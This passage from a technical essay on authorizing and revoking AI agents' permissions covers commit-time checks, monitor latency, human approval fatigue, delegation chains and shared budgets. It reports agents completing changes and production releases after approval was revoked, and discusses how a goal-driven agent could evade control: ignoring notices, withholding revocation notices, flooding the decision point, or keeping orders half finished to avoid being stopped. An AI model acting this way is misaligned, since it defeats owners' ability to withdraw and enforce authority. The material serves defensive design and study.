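| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable 5 has fewer runs because Anthropic's interface refused the rest under its cybersecurity rules.

An agent that gets no signal may have no way to learn that an approval was withdrawn. But in 14 of the 36 runs without a signal, the agent's ordinary reading tools would have revealed the withdrawal, and the first four models still each completed between 8 and 13 of those tasks without authority. The status tool helped only when an agent used it. GPT-5.6 Sol used it after the withdrawal in 34 of 36 runs, and Sonnet 5.5 in 12. A notice can also arrive too late. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures, Qwen had sent its change together with the preparatory step, before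 the notice could arrive.

These agents had no reason to want the unauthorized change, so the experiment measures how attentive they were. An agent with its own goal could read the notice and proceed anyway.

Some frameworks give even an attentive agent no chance to react to changes made while a call awaits approval. LangChain's approval feature waits for a person's decision and then runs the call without checking anything again. In 23 runs where the owner changed something during the wait, LangChain applied all 28 of the agent's pending changes. In matched runs with the commit-time check, the system refused all 28.

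Another experiment followed agents through whole programming jobs in OpenHands, an open-source framework for coding agents. The agent had to fix a bug, test the fix and publish it to production, the version that customers use. After the agent had read its approval, the owner revoked it without notice. GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.5 each did four such runs with the check and four without it:

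| | Runs | Published to production anyway | Published to staging | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check only that the target is unchanged | 12 | 12 | n/a | n/a |
| Commit-time check | 12 | 0 | 11 | 1 |

The agents had separate approval for staging, a test environment. The release instructions named staging as the fallback, so the result shows that a job can continue after a refusal if the agent is given a permitted alternative, but it doesn't show that agents would find one on their own. The two smaller models rarely reached the publishing step.

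The zero in the table follows from the design, since a service that checks for revoked approvals will refuse to act on one. The 12 unauthorized releases are more informative because all the code passed its tests, so anyone judging the agents by test results would have counted the releases as successes. Similarly, the official scorer of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, gave full marks to 13 runs in which agents changed an account after the owner had revoked permission.

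The check can also refuse harmless work. In the LangChain tests, each approval depended on the version of the whole ticket, so an edit to a field the agent never used still voided it. This caused three or four refusals for each model. A narrower premise would avoid them, but someone has to work out which fields matter.

There is little outside evidence on the method. Santos-Grueiro reports that a researcher with a competing design rebuilt the method and found 44.5 percent of its commits invalid. Santos-Grueiro objects that the rebuilt version used a different policy and final check.

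### What revocation cannot undo

All these methods stop only future effects. If the purchasing agent has already sent the order desk the highest price the firm will pay, the supplier will still know it after the task is closed. Santos-Grueiro excludes information already disclosed from the guarantee and notes that if sending a request discloses information, the check is needed at the point of sending. This may be earlier than an owner expects, since a question to an outside search service discloses its wording even if the agent never uses the answer.

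Some effects have a partial remedy. The firm can replace a leaked password, which makes the old one useless, but it can't replace a customer's leaked home address. It can ask the supplier to refund a payment, but the supplier may refuse.

Delaying an act can keep it revocable for longer. If the mail server holds each message for ten minutes and checks the grant again before sending it, the manager has ten minutes to intervene. That delay is reasonable for a receipt to the bookkeeper, but it would make a negotiation with a supplier very slow.

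The firm can therefore decide when to check permission based on how much damage an action could do. Reading the supplier's stock levels on an hour-old permission does little damage, but payments and messages sent outside the firm need a check in the same step that carries them out.

### When stopping does harm

A revocation can also leave a job half done. In one LangChain test, all five models submitted two changes to the same ticket at once, both approved for version 7 of the ticket. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, which voided the approval for the second, so the system refused it. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemma and Fable 5 obtained a new approval and finished the job. Sonnet 5.5 and Qwen left the second change undone. If the two changes had been a withdrawal from one account and a deposit into another, stopping after the first would have left the money in neither account.

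If one service controls both changes, it can treat them as a single effect, so either both happen or neither does. This is harder across companies. The purchasing agent pays through a bank and sends the delivery address to a supplier, and the bank and the supplier have no common lock.

Lazouski's cost table can include this harm. Suppose that stopping the agent between payment and delivery instructions costs a further 80, whether or not the revocation was justified. Revoking is then worth −85 if the policy is satisfied and −70 if it is violated. The threshold falls from 0.81 to 0.22, so the monitor could let the agent continue even when the agent had probably lost its permission. If the further cost were above 110, the monitor would never stop the agent, even if a violation were certain. An agent could exploit this to avoid revocation by always keeping an order half finished.

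When the evidence is doubtful, Lazouski's policies let a monitor fetch a fresh value, suspend the session or notify an administrator before revoking access. A "held" phase in UCON+ could also restrict the agent to sending the delivery address. Before the task begins, the firm should list the actions the agent may still take in this phase and limit them to orders paid for before the revocation. Better still, the firm could send the address with its own software and then cut the agent off completely.

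## What the checks cost in time

If the firm checks every payment and message at the moment it takes effect, the agent has to wait for each check. Wei and Xiong warn that a monitor that is too slow "gets bypassed". The delay of one check is roughly a sum:

delay = fetching attributes + evaluating rules + network travel + locking and recording + judgment by a model or a person

Current software evaluates rules in about a millisecond or less. A model usually takes a second or two to judge a call, and a person may take hours.

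### Fetching attributes and evaluating rules

The most detailed timings for usage control are ten years old. Carniani, D'Arenzo and colleagues (2016), in *Usage Control on Cloud systems*, added it to OpenNebula, software for running a private cloud. Their system could suspend a customer's virtual machine (a rented computer that exists only in software) if the customer's reputation fell. They measured how long the first decision took:

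| Where the attributes were | 10 attributes | 100 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| On the same machine | 22 ms | 95 ms |
| In one remote database | 100 ms | 180 ms |
| In two remote databases | 160 ms | 240 ms |
| In five remote databases | 350 ms | 430 ms |

Ninety extra attributes added about 80 milliseconds, but spreading ten attributes over five databases instead of one added 250 milliseconds. The purchasing agent's firm would therefore save time by keeping the task status, budget and alert level in one place. In OpenNebula, the checks added only 0.5 to 2.7 percent to the time needed to start a machine. The delay would probably matter more for an agent, which makes many more requests, most of them short.

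Revocation was slower when many sessions depended on the same attribute. With 1,024 sessions running, the system took about 11 seconds after a reputation changed to decide which to stop. It then sent a single message listing them all, so even the first session it had decided to stop kept running until all the decisions were made.

By 2024, a usage control service on a laptop could cancel an access token about 55 milliseconds after an attribute changed. Small networked devices that polled the service every 15 seconds detected the cancellation about 7.5 seconds later on average. Pushed notices reached devices within a few hundredths of a second.

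Rule evaluation has also become much faster. Hariri timed the UCON+ engine against Balana, the engine inside the OpenNebula system. With five to twenty attributes, UCON+ read and evaluated a policy in 0.7 to 1.1 milliseconds, while Balana took 33 to 43 milliseconds. When UCON+ had already read the policy, evaluation alone took 0.11 to 0.38 milliseconds. These figures exclude the time spent fetching attributes, which was most of the total in OpenNebula's tests with remote databases. Hariri compared UCON+ only with Balana, so the results are weak evidence of how UCON+ ranks among current engines.

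Rule checks built for agents are about as fast. *AgentWall* (2026) reports an average of 0.198 milliseconds for a layer that runs on the user's computer, though it tested only a handful of actions. *Sapien* (2026), which describes a policy engine that tracks an agent's earlier calls, also puts rule evaluation below one millisecond, but intercepting and logging each call took another 15 to 45 milliseconds.

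### How the work grows with the grant

In AGAC, Wei and Xiong's model of permitted effects, rechecking one call takes O(|C|) time, where |C| is the number of entries in the grant, and checking a plan of n calls takes O(n × |C|). These bounds assume that the grant and effect contracts are finite in size and that data labels have a limited number of levels.

The agent's context doesn't appear in the formula, so checking a call takes no longer after the agent has read a thousand pages than at the start. The bound treats the size of an effect contract as a constant. But if a contract lists k effects, a simple implementation may compare each with every entry in the grant, making k × |C| comparisons in total. For a call with two effects and the restocking grant's four entries, that is eight comparisons.

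Frequent replanning multiplies this work. Suppose an agent revises its plan after each of 200 calls. If the system checks the whole remaining plan every time, it checks 200 + 199 + … + 1 = 20,100 calls instead of 200. At eight comparisons per call and an assumed microsecond per comparison, the checks still take only 0.16 seconds in total.

The formula counts computation steps, so it leaves out time spent waiting for a remote budget record or the office manager's approval. Passing authority to sub-agents adds little time by comparison. Wei and Xiong cite a report on cA2A, an extension of the A2A protocol, in which verifying a chain of delegated credentials took about 0.22 milliseconds per hop. At that rate, five hops would add about 1.1 milliseconds.

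### Locking and recording

Commit-time authorization, which checks authority in the same step as the effect, also has to lock or reserve something. Santos-Grueiro compared CommitGate, which performs this check, with a simpler program that enforced the same policy. CommitGate's median time to admit a request was 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than the simpler program's, averaged over repeated runs. The complete path, including network requests and database writes, took 47 to 57 milliseconds, of which CommitGate added less than 1 millisecond on average. Putting the approval service and the resource service on separate cloud machines added 2.4 to 3.0 milliseconds.

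Contention can add far more delay than the check itself. When sixteen workers tried to change the same record at once, one succeeded and the other fifteen failed because the first change had made their approvals outdated. If the workers were agents, each of the fifteen would need a new approval and probably another model step, which takes seconds.

When the sixteen workers shared one client program, the median delay between getting a reservation and using it was 342 milliseconds, so almost every 100-millisecond reservation expired unused. Giving each worker its own program cut the delay to about 21 milliseconds, and at least 95 percent of the changes to separate records succeeded. Longer reservations would also have avoided most of the failures, but they would have stayed usable for longer after a revocation.

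### Asking a model

A rule can compare an amount with a balance, but judging whether a message fits the user's request may require a language model. Small models can do this quickly. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) reports that its model took 26.8 milliseconds per check on an H100 data-center processor, while the web agent it checked took 2.86 seconds per action. However, the model blocked only 72 percent of the actions that broke the policy.

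A judge that explains its decisions takes longer. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) compares two judges on the same processor. The agent they monitored ran on GPT-5.5 and took 3.75 seconds per step. Llama Guard, which returns only "safe" or "unsafe", added 0.15 seconds. Safety Sentry added 1.57 seconds, about 42 percent of the agent's own time, but it also gave a reason and, when it referred the decision to a person, a question to ask them.

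Some calls take much longer than average. In *Parallax* (2026), a judge reached over the internet took 2.1 seconds at the median and 4.8 seconds at the 99th percentile, so a task of 200 calls would probably include about two delays of 4.8 seconds or more. Designs that rely on larger models can be even slower. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) found that three such designs added between 7.59 and 22.81 seconds to each simulated robot task, while AgentSpec's fixed rules added almost no time.

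Agents can also finish fewer tasks when review is faster. In *Jev-Guard* (2026), a fast guard took 1.33 seconds per ordinary task and a model judge took 4.80. Both stopped every attack from reaching its goal, but agents completed 51 of 64 ordinary tasks with the fast guard and 57 with the judge.

Calling the model judge less often reduces delay. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) settles most decisions with quick checks and sends 3.1 percent to the judge. This cuts the average delay per task from 2.40 seconds to 0.073 seconds.

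Claude Code's auto mode also works in stages, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. File reads and edits inside the project skip the classifier. A fast filter either allows or flags each of the other calls, and the model reasons at length only about those flagged. This slower second stage made auto mode less annoying to use by reducing false alarms from 8.5 to 0.4 percent of harmless calls. However, the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6 to 17 percent in a set of 52 real cases.

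Refusals also take time, because the agent has to run another model step after each blocked call. In *Sapien*, that step took 4.4 to 10.7 seconds. *PolicyGuard* (2026) includes such extra steps in its measurements, and its model-based checks added 13.0 to 44.8 seconds to a customer-service task, depending on the model.

Writing the policy can take longer than enforcing it. Sapien's model took 43 to 148 seconds per task to write one. On long office tasks that agents completed both with and without a policy, the policy reduced planning steps by about 20 percent, apparently because it guided the agent through the job. But the average time across all the long tasks rose from 548 to 679 seconds.

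### A budget for 200 calls

Suppose the purchasing agent makes 200 tool calls, one after another, and 40 of them change something. At 3.75 seconds per step, the agent's own work takes 12.5 minutes. The basic checks might then cost:

| Part of the check | Time each | Basis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate rules, 200 calls | 1 ms | high end of recent figures | 0.2 s |
| Intercept and log, 200 calls | 30 ms | middle of the range in *Sapien* | 6 s |
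| Fetch attributes from one remote database, 200 calls | 80 ms | Carniani and colleagues, 2016 | 16 s |
| Reserve and commit, 40 calls | 55 ms | Santos-Grueiro | 2.2 s |

The checks take about 24 seconds in total, two-thirds of it spent fetching attributes. The 2016 figure may be too high for current hardware, and the firm could save most of that time by keeping the attributes next to the decision point.

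The second regime adds a model judge to every call, at Safety Sentry's 1.57 seconds. The third instead sends one call in twenty to a person, which makes ten approvals. The number of changes and both human response times are assumptions:

| Regime | Added time | Compared with the agent's 12.5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 24 seconds | 3% more |
| Rules and a model judge | 5 minutes 38 seconds | 45% more |
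| Rules and a person who answers in 30 seconds | 5 minutes 24 seconds | 43% more |
| Rules and a person who answers in 40 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes | 32 times as long again |

Using the judge for only 3.1 percent of calls would reduce the second regime's time to about 34 seconds. If the system refused four calls and each refusal delayed the agent by 7 to 11 seconds, the refusals alone would add more time than all 200 rule checks.

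A person watching the screen adds about as much time as a model that judges every call. The 40-minute figure matches the time the office manager took to approve the toner order, and most of that would be waiting, not reading. The agent could do other work meanwhile if its next steps didn't depend on the answer.

### Asking a person

A person who answers quickly may not have read the request. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most prompts probably concern safe commands, so Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers were each asked to approve one clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent refused, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command came early in a session and about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more prompts.

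Anthropic sells the product that did better, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. Even so, the decline over a session is a reason for concern about the third regime. A manager supervising five such tasks at once would receive 50 prompts.

Some users stop reviewing agents' actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval. Some users faced hundreds of approval prompts per session. In 31 reports, the prompt didn't show what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script does.

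The firm should use fixed rules to send the manager the calls that could do the most damage, such as large payments or mail to a new address. If the system chose one call in twenty at random, a dangerous call would reach the manager 5 percent of the time. A manager who caught 17 percent of those would stop fewer than one in a hundred dangerous calls.

More informative prompts help people reject unsafe requests. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), people approved 55.0 percent of unsafe requests with a conventional prompt and 24.2 percent with one designed to explain the consequences. Approval of legitimate requests also fell, from 91.7 to 85.8 percent. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. People shown the same facts in a plain chronological log approved 32.5 percent of unsafe requests, and the difference between the log and the explanatory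 prompt could be due to chance.

Another way to reduce interruptions is to ask for one decision on an abstract plan instead of one for every step, as in systems described in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Anthropic found that users rejected 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of individual requests. Users may read plans more carefully, or plans may give them more to object to. Either way, the approval is of little use if the agent later changes its plan without new approval.

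A system can also turn a user's answer into a rule for similar calls, as ConLeash does. Li and colleagues report that ConLeash's own processing takes just 8.2 milliseconds per step. In their study, people chose lasting permissions with a limited scope 3.5 times as often as they chose blanket permissions for a tool in the ordinary interface.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reports that harmless office tasks triggered an average of 0.75 approval prompts each and were all completed, though programs stood in for the people giving approval. The paper also compares ways of choosing what to ask about, and their ranking depends on how quickly it assumes people tire.

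### When the decision point is down

Each component that a check depends on can fail, so adding components makes outages more common. Assume a check depends on a decision point, two attribute stores and a model judge, and each works 99.9 percent of the time, independently of the others. All four then work at once 0.999⁴ ≈ 99.6 percent of the time, so the system can't complete a check for about 35 hours a year.

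During an outage, the enforcement point can refuse calls or let them through. Wei and Xiong require it to refuse calls when it can't reach the ledger that records spending. If a payment service never confirms a payment, the ledger counts the money as spent until someone finds out what happened. The firm may have to delay a legitimate order, but it won't exceed its budget. Santos-Grueiro also requires refusal when evidence is missing, but did not test an outage of the service that issues approvals.

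Letting calls through when the decision point is down keeps work moving, but it gives an attacker a reason to cause an outage. An agent with its own goal could also cause one by flooding the decision point with requests. Refusing calls during an outage lets an outsider halt the firm's purchasing by overloading the decision point. That usually does less harm than unchecked payments, though it could leave an order half finished.

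The firm could refuse payments during an outage but still allow harmless reads. It could also store a copy of its fixed rules at the enforcement point. The mail server could then keep enforcing the list of two permitted addresses without contacting anything else.

Claude Code falls back on a person instead. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, a session starts in manual approval if auto mode is unavailable, including when Anthropic has temporarily turned it off. This is cautious if the person reads each request. But an outage could send the office manager dozens of prompts in one afternoon, and Anthropic's testers approved about 95 percent of dangerous commands after 50 prompts. The firm would be safer refusing payments and outgoing mail until the checks work again.

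## Sub-agents and shared budgets

Suppose the purchasing agent starts two sub-agents, one to buy toner and one to buy paper, and asks an agent at the supplier to arrange delivery. All three need some authority. The easiest approach is to give each a copy of the purchasing agent's token, but then each can do everything the purchasing agent can.

### The confused deputy

An agent that keeps the authority and acts on its helpers' requests faces another risk, which Norman Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A company let customers run a compiler on its shared computer. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so it had permission to write to files there. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output. One customer gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

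The customer did not have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it used that permission to carry out the customer's request. The operating system checked only whether the compiler could write to the file.

An agent becomes a deputy of this kind when it takes requests from others who lack some of its authority. Even if the toner agent can't make payments, it can ask the purchasing agent to order twelve boxes from a seller the toner agent chose. The payment passes every check, because the purchasing agent is allowed to pay. Wei and Xiong point out that every sub-agent adds another deputy, and that each deputy's judgment comes from a model.

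### Capabilities and macaroons

Hardy's remedy was capabilities, the unforgeable tickets that each name an object and some rights. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name, and the compiler would use that capability to write the output. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not direct the compiler to write to it. Similarly, the toner agent would have to send its own authority to pay with its request. This works only if software ties each request to the capability that came with it. If a model holds twenty capabilities and chooses among them, planted text can still influence its choice.

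An agent should also be able to pass on less than it has, which is known as attenuation. Birgisson and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, designed a token that any holder can restrict further but not widen. The restrictions are called caveats. For the purchasing agent's mail, the token might develop like this:

s₀ = MAC(k, token number)

s₁ = MAC(s₀, "expires at 5:00")

s₂ = MAC(s₁, "recipient is the order desk")

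MAC is a function that turns a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can feasibly recover the key from the code. The mail server has the secret key k. Each code is the key for the next one, and the token contains all the caveats but only the latest code.

The purchasing agent receives s₁, adds the second caveat without contacting the mail server, and gives the toner agent s₂. The toner agent can add a third caveat but can't remove the second without s₁, which it never received. The mail server recalculates the codes from k, compares the last one with the code in the token, and tests every caveat.

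Anyone who copies a macaroon can use it, so Wei and Xiong would leave credentials with a "custodian", a separate service that makes approved calls for the agents. Any server that can check a macaroon also has the key to create new ones, which is awkward when the servers belong to different companies. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposed a format that lets others verify a token without being able to issue one. Niyikiza submitted the proposal to the IETF as an individual, and it expired in September 2026.

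### Why delegation cannot amplify authority

In AGAC, Wei and Xiong's model, attenuation applies to the whole grant. A sub-grant γ′ is no wider than the original grant γ, written γ′ ≤ γ, if all four of these hold:

| Part of the grant | Requirement | For the toner agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted effects, C | C′ ⊆ C | may pay for toner but not paper |
| Obligations, O | O ⊆ O′ | still needs the manager's approval for large orders |
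| Limits on which sources may settle open details, X | X ⊆ X′ | may take the order desk's address only from the firm's directory |
| Validity conditions, Δ | Δ′ implies Δ | expires at 3:00 instead of 5:00 |

They prove by induction that if every delegation follows this rule, no sub-agent can have a wider grant than the original, γ₀. The original grant is no wider than itself. If the grant after n delegations is no wider than γ₀, neither is the next, because it is no wider than the grant it came from and all four relations are transitive. An enforcement point permits only effects in the grant presented to it, so it never permits an effect outside C₀.

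This proof holds for any number of sub-agents. When agents can create more agents, no general algorithm can decide which agents might eventually obtain which rights, but the theorem still shows that no agent can obtain a right outside the original grant.

The proof assumes that nobody can forge a grant and that every effect passes an enforcement point able to evaluate the grant's terms. The credential must therefore include those terms, not just a label such as "mail". As with AGAC's other guarantees, actual effects stay within the grant only if the effect contracts are true. The theorem covers only authority that comes from one original grant, so a sub-agent that works for both the office manager and the bookkeeper may have more authority than either gave it.

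### Tests of delegation chains

Rishabh Poddar, Aaron Fulkerson and Imran Siddique built such checks into cA2A, their extension of the A2A protocol. All three are executives of OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing software, Converge Digest reports. According to Wei and Xiong, the technical report on cA2A describes attenuation checks on 5,400 generated delegation chains. The system also rejected attempts to reuse a credential within a chain and to splice part of one chain into another. Generated chains are good for finding errors in the checking code, but they contain only the kinds of widening that the generator can produce.

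A test of a different A2A design shows why signatures alone are not enough. Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, simulated a four-party healthcare reimbursement. Each request was signed, and the system separately tracked who was calling and where the authority had originated. It rejected 14 of 15 attacks but missed one because it did not check whether the meaning of the authority had narrowed as it passed along the chain. Without that check, an agent allowed to review a claim could perhaps pass on authority to approve it, even with every signature valid.

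The service at the end of a chain also has to check every link. The IETF draft *Agent Delegation Profile* (2026), another individual proposal, argues that if a service checks only the last link, an agent in the middle can widen its authority or extend its expiry date unnoticed.

Developers can enforce narrowing through the structure of the credential or through rules that each recipient evaluates. *InterSAGE* (2026) takes the first approach and contrasts it with *AIP* (Prakash, 2026), which puts rules in its tokens. Rules can express more, but every recipient needs software to run them, and an attacker could send rules complicated enough to tie up the recipient's computer, so Prakash limits evaluation to 1,000 iterations. He also notes that his signed chains don't stop a careless or dishonest service from skipping the checks, or prove that an agent has finished a job, since the agent signs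 its own completion report.

### Why separate limits do not add up

Suppose the firm has $100 left, and the toner and paper agents each have permission to spend up to that amount. They might then act at almost the same moment:

| Step | Toner agent | Paper agent | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads a balance of $100 | | $0 |
| 2 | | reads a balance of $100 | $0 |
| 3 | pays $80 | | $80 |
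| 4 | | pays $80 | $160 |

Each $80 payment is within the $100 limit its agent read, but together the two payments exceed the budget by $60. If each agent's software then calculates the new balance from the $100 it read, the record will show $20 left.

The delegation theorem doesn't prevent two sub-agents from together overspending a shared $100 budget. Each sub-grant contains "spend up to $100", which is also in the original grant, so neither sub-grant is wider than the original. Wei and Xiong explain that authority depends on whether the grant contains a permission, not on the total the sub-grants allow.

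Limits based on an agent's history have a similar weakness. The firm may forbid any agent that has read a confidential file from sending outside mail. If the toner agent reads the file and tells the paper agent what the file contains, the paper agent can still mail that information out, because its own record doesn't show that it read the file. The firm could instead keep one record for the whole task, or label the information and keep the label attached when agents pass it on.

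### Reserving the budget or splitting it

AGAC prevents overspending with a shared ledger that checks the balance and reserves the money in one indivisible step. When the toner agent reserves $80, only $20 remains available, so the ledger rejects the paper agent's request for $80 even if it arrives a millisecond later. The reservation is committed if the toner payment succeeds and released if it fails, which makes the money available again.

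The proof that this protects a budget B rests on one inequality:

reserved + committed ≤ B

Reserved and committed spending both start at zero, so their sum is within the shared budget B. The ledger accepts a reservation only if the sum will stay within B, and completing a payment moves money from reserved to committed without changing the sum. Committed spending therefore can't exceed B, no matter how many sub-agents there are or when they act. Each payment also has a key that stays the same if the agent retries it, so the payment service can recognize a duplicate.

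Mehrnoosh Shakarami and Ravi Sandhu proposed dividing mutable attributes into quotas beforehand. If the toner and paper agents each get $50 of a $100 budget, they can't overspend it, and neither has to check a shared ledger. But neither can place an $80 order, so the whole $100 may go unused. A split of $80 and $20 would allow one such order, but the firm would have to know in advance which agent would need it.

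Per-agent quotas waste more of the budget as the number of agents grows. Suppose five sub-agents share $500 and each order costs $60. With quotas of $100, each agent can place one order, and $200 goes unused. With a shared ledger, they can place eight orders in total, and only $20 goes unused.

| | Shared ledger | Quotas set beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Unused budget | money reserved for orders that later fail is unavailable in the meantime | leftovers in each quota, which other agents can't use |
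| Waiting | every payment needs a reservation | none, until an agent needs a larger quota |
| If the ledger is down | payments stop | agents can spend what is left of their quotas |
| After the owner cancels the task | the ledger refuses new reservations | agents can spend their quotas until a notice arrives or the quotas expire |

For the purchasing agent, the shared ledger is better, because a reservation takes far less time than the model takes to choose its next call. Quotas make more sense for scripts that make thousands of small purchases, or for agents that lose their connection. The firm could also combine the two by having the ledger issue quotas of $20 and refill them as needed. This would avoid most requests to the ledger and limit how much money sits unused.

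Neither method limits spending across tasks. If somebody divides a job into three tasks with a $500 budget each, the total limit becomes $1,500. Wei and Xiong propose a rolling budget for each person or organization, from which every task must reserve its share. Every task under that budget then depends on one central record.

### What gets lost in translation

Sub-agents often work in systems that describe permissions in their own ways. Wei and Xiong give the example of a policy to "send summary *S* to Alice". The firm's login service turns it into a token that means "may send mail", and the mail server checks only that the token is valid, so the restriction to *S* and Alice is lost.

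Their composition theorem describes this loss. Let ⟦R⟧ be the set of effects that policy R permits, and let τ(R) be its translation for the next system. In their model, a translation keeps the permitted actions but drops any restriction that the next system can't express. Dropping a restriction can only allow more, so:

⟦R⟧ ⊆ ⟦τ(R)⟧

For example, if the sender can read three documents and has 200 contacts, the original policy allows one pairing of document and recipient, while "may send mail" allows 600.

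If a message passes two enforcement points, the first applying R₁ and the second applying the translation of R₂, it must satisfy both. The chain permits only:

⟦R₁⟧ ∩ ⟦τ(R₂)⟧

A loose token therefore does no harm as long as every message also passes through a gateway that still enforces "*S* to Alice". It becomes dangerous when a sub-agent presents it directly to the mail server, bypassing the gateway.

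If every translation preserves the exact meaning of the policy and the labels on the data, no restriction is lost, however long the chain. This part of the theorem follows almost directly from its assumption, but it gives engineers a condition to test at each boundary.

Wei and Xiong propose adding four fields to messages between agents: the data's label, a short fingerprint of the policy, the version of the grant, and a sequence number. The fingerprint lets the receiving system detect that a restriction has disappeared, but not identify it. A2A tasks lack even a declared intent, according to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), so the supplier's agent may receive a request without any standard statement of its purpose. Until protocols include these fields, the safer rule is to refuse a translation that would drop a restriction.

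### Tying the agent to a person

A supplier at the end of a long chain may need to know whose authority it is relying on. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a credential that lets an outside service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has authorized the actions. A digital signature ties the credential to the person's identity, which could be an email account, an employee account or a stronger form of identification. The design extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related standard for logins.

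The credential can also describe what the agent cannot do. In one example, a doctor's agent logs in to a medical portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The agent can't process video, so it misses a specialist's recorded assessment and bases its recommendation on the text alone. If the agent's credential had stated this limitation, the portal could have prompted a person to review the recording.

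Many agents log in as the user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, recommends that agents instead keep their own identity and prove they are acting on someone's behalf. The paper also notes that no popular protocol supports an agent that serves several people with different permissions, such as an agent in a team's chat channel.

Naming a person gives the supplier somebody to hold responsible, but it doesn't make the agent's actions any safer. If the office manager leaves the firm, the cautious response is to suspend the agent and all its sub-agents until somebody else issues a new grant.

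### Revocation down a chain

Suspending every sub-agent is sometimes excessive. Suppose the purchasing agent and a bookkeeping agent each give the toner agent permission to read the firm's price records, and the toner agent passes this permission to a delivery agent at another company. If the purchasing agent withdraws its permission, the toner agent and the delivery agent should keep their access, because the bookkeeping agent still authorizes it.

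Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat the agents as a network G, in which each link e is one delegation. An agent is authorized if at least one unbroken chain connects it to a trusted starting point. Withdrawing link e should then remove exactly these agents:

reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

The first term is the set of agents with a valid chain before the withdrawal, and the formula subtracts those that still have one afterward. The formula doesn't suit policies that require two approvals at once, because losing either approval should end the permission.

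Simpler methods can revoke too much or too little. Revoking everything below the withdrawn link would cut off the toner agent while it is still working for the bookkeeping agent. Revoking only within the firm would miss the delivery agent when it should lose access. Liu and colleagues compared the methods on 1,960 withdrawals, using records from workflows in LangGraph, a framework for multi-agent systems. Revoking everything below the link was correct in 35.7 percent of cases. Revoking only within one company's systems was correct in 49.0 percent, and it missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where the revocation should have crossed a company boundary. The researchers designed the workflows themselves, so these percentages don't show how common the errors are in practice.

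When several links are withdrawn at once, the system has to account for all of them in a single calculation. If the purchasing agent and the bookkeeping agent both withdraw their permission, the toner agent should lose access. But a system that considers each withdrawal separately will find that the other link still supports the toner agent and revoke nothing. In about 21 percent of the cases tested on random networks, this mistake left at least one agent with access it should have lost.

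For a network of 2,000 agents, finding the right set took about 2 milliseconds and verifying the signed evidence took 464 milliseconds. The system does this once for each revocation, not for each tool call.

Keeping the toner agent authorized can recreate the confused deputy problem. If the purchasing agent withdraws its permission because the manager canceled the toner order, the toner agent could still continue the order using its access from the bookkeeping agent. To prevent this, each call should identify the grant it relies on, and the enforcement point should check that the call fits that grant's task.

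Liu and colleagues leave other software to deliver revocation notices. If each agent in a chain takes 2 seconds to pass a notice to the next, the fifth agent receives it 8 seconds after the first. An agent could also withhold the notice to preserve its own authority or that of its sub-agents. The notices should therefore go directly to the enforcement points.

Wei and Xiong's grant versions, which work much like Shajari's epochs, can stop a whole chain without notifying any agent. When the manager cancels the task, the ledger rejects new reservations under the old version, which stops spending by every sub-agent at once, including those the manager didn't know about. Reading files and sending mail don't involve the budget, so the file and mail servers also need to check the version.

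## Where the approach fails against a capable agent with a goal

When the ledger rejects an old grant version, every sub-agent loses access to the money, whatever it was trying to do. The strongest argument for authorization as a control layer is that it doesn't depend on the agent's motives. In AGAC, Wei and Xiong's model of permitted effects, the proof that every effect stays within the grant makes no assumptions about what the agent wants. If every effect passes an enforcement point and every effect contract is true, the purchasing agent can't spend $501, whether it is honest, deceived or hostile.

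Training gives no such bound, because past good behavior is only evidence of how an agent will act next. Wei and Xiong therefore call authorization, not model alignment, the control plane for agents. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) takes the same position on individual tool calls. It cites a test in which agents leaked Social Security numbers after someone changed a single verb in the request. A rule about who may receive those numbers would produce the same decision whatever the verb.

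Enforcement software can also do very well in tests. In *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (2026), none of 6,240 hostile authorization attempts got past the software that approves an agent's actions. A separate program, built to try to escape, then attempted 1,000 changes to its own system. The software blocked all 704 that touched the protected core and allowed the other 296, which were harmless.

If the 6,240 attempts were a random sample, zero successes would mean, with 95 percent confidence, that the true success rate is below about 1 in 2,000. But a capable agent doesn't choose its attempts at random, and it can keep using any gap it finds.

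### Five grades of adversary

Wei and Xiong grade adversaries by what they control:

| Tier | What the adversary controls | In the restocking job | What the guarantee then depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | text that the agent reads | a line planted in a supplier file | a grant that arrives separately from the text |
| A2 | also the descriptions of tools | a false description of the ordering tool | effect contracts that don't come from the description |
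| A3 | another agent in the chain | the supplier's delivery agent | a narrower grant for that agent, with checks on its calls |
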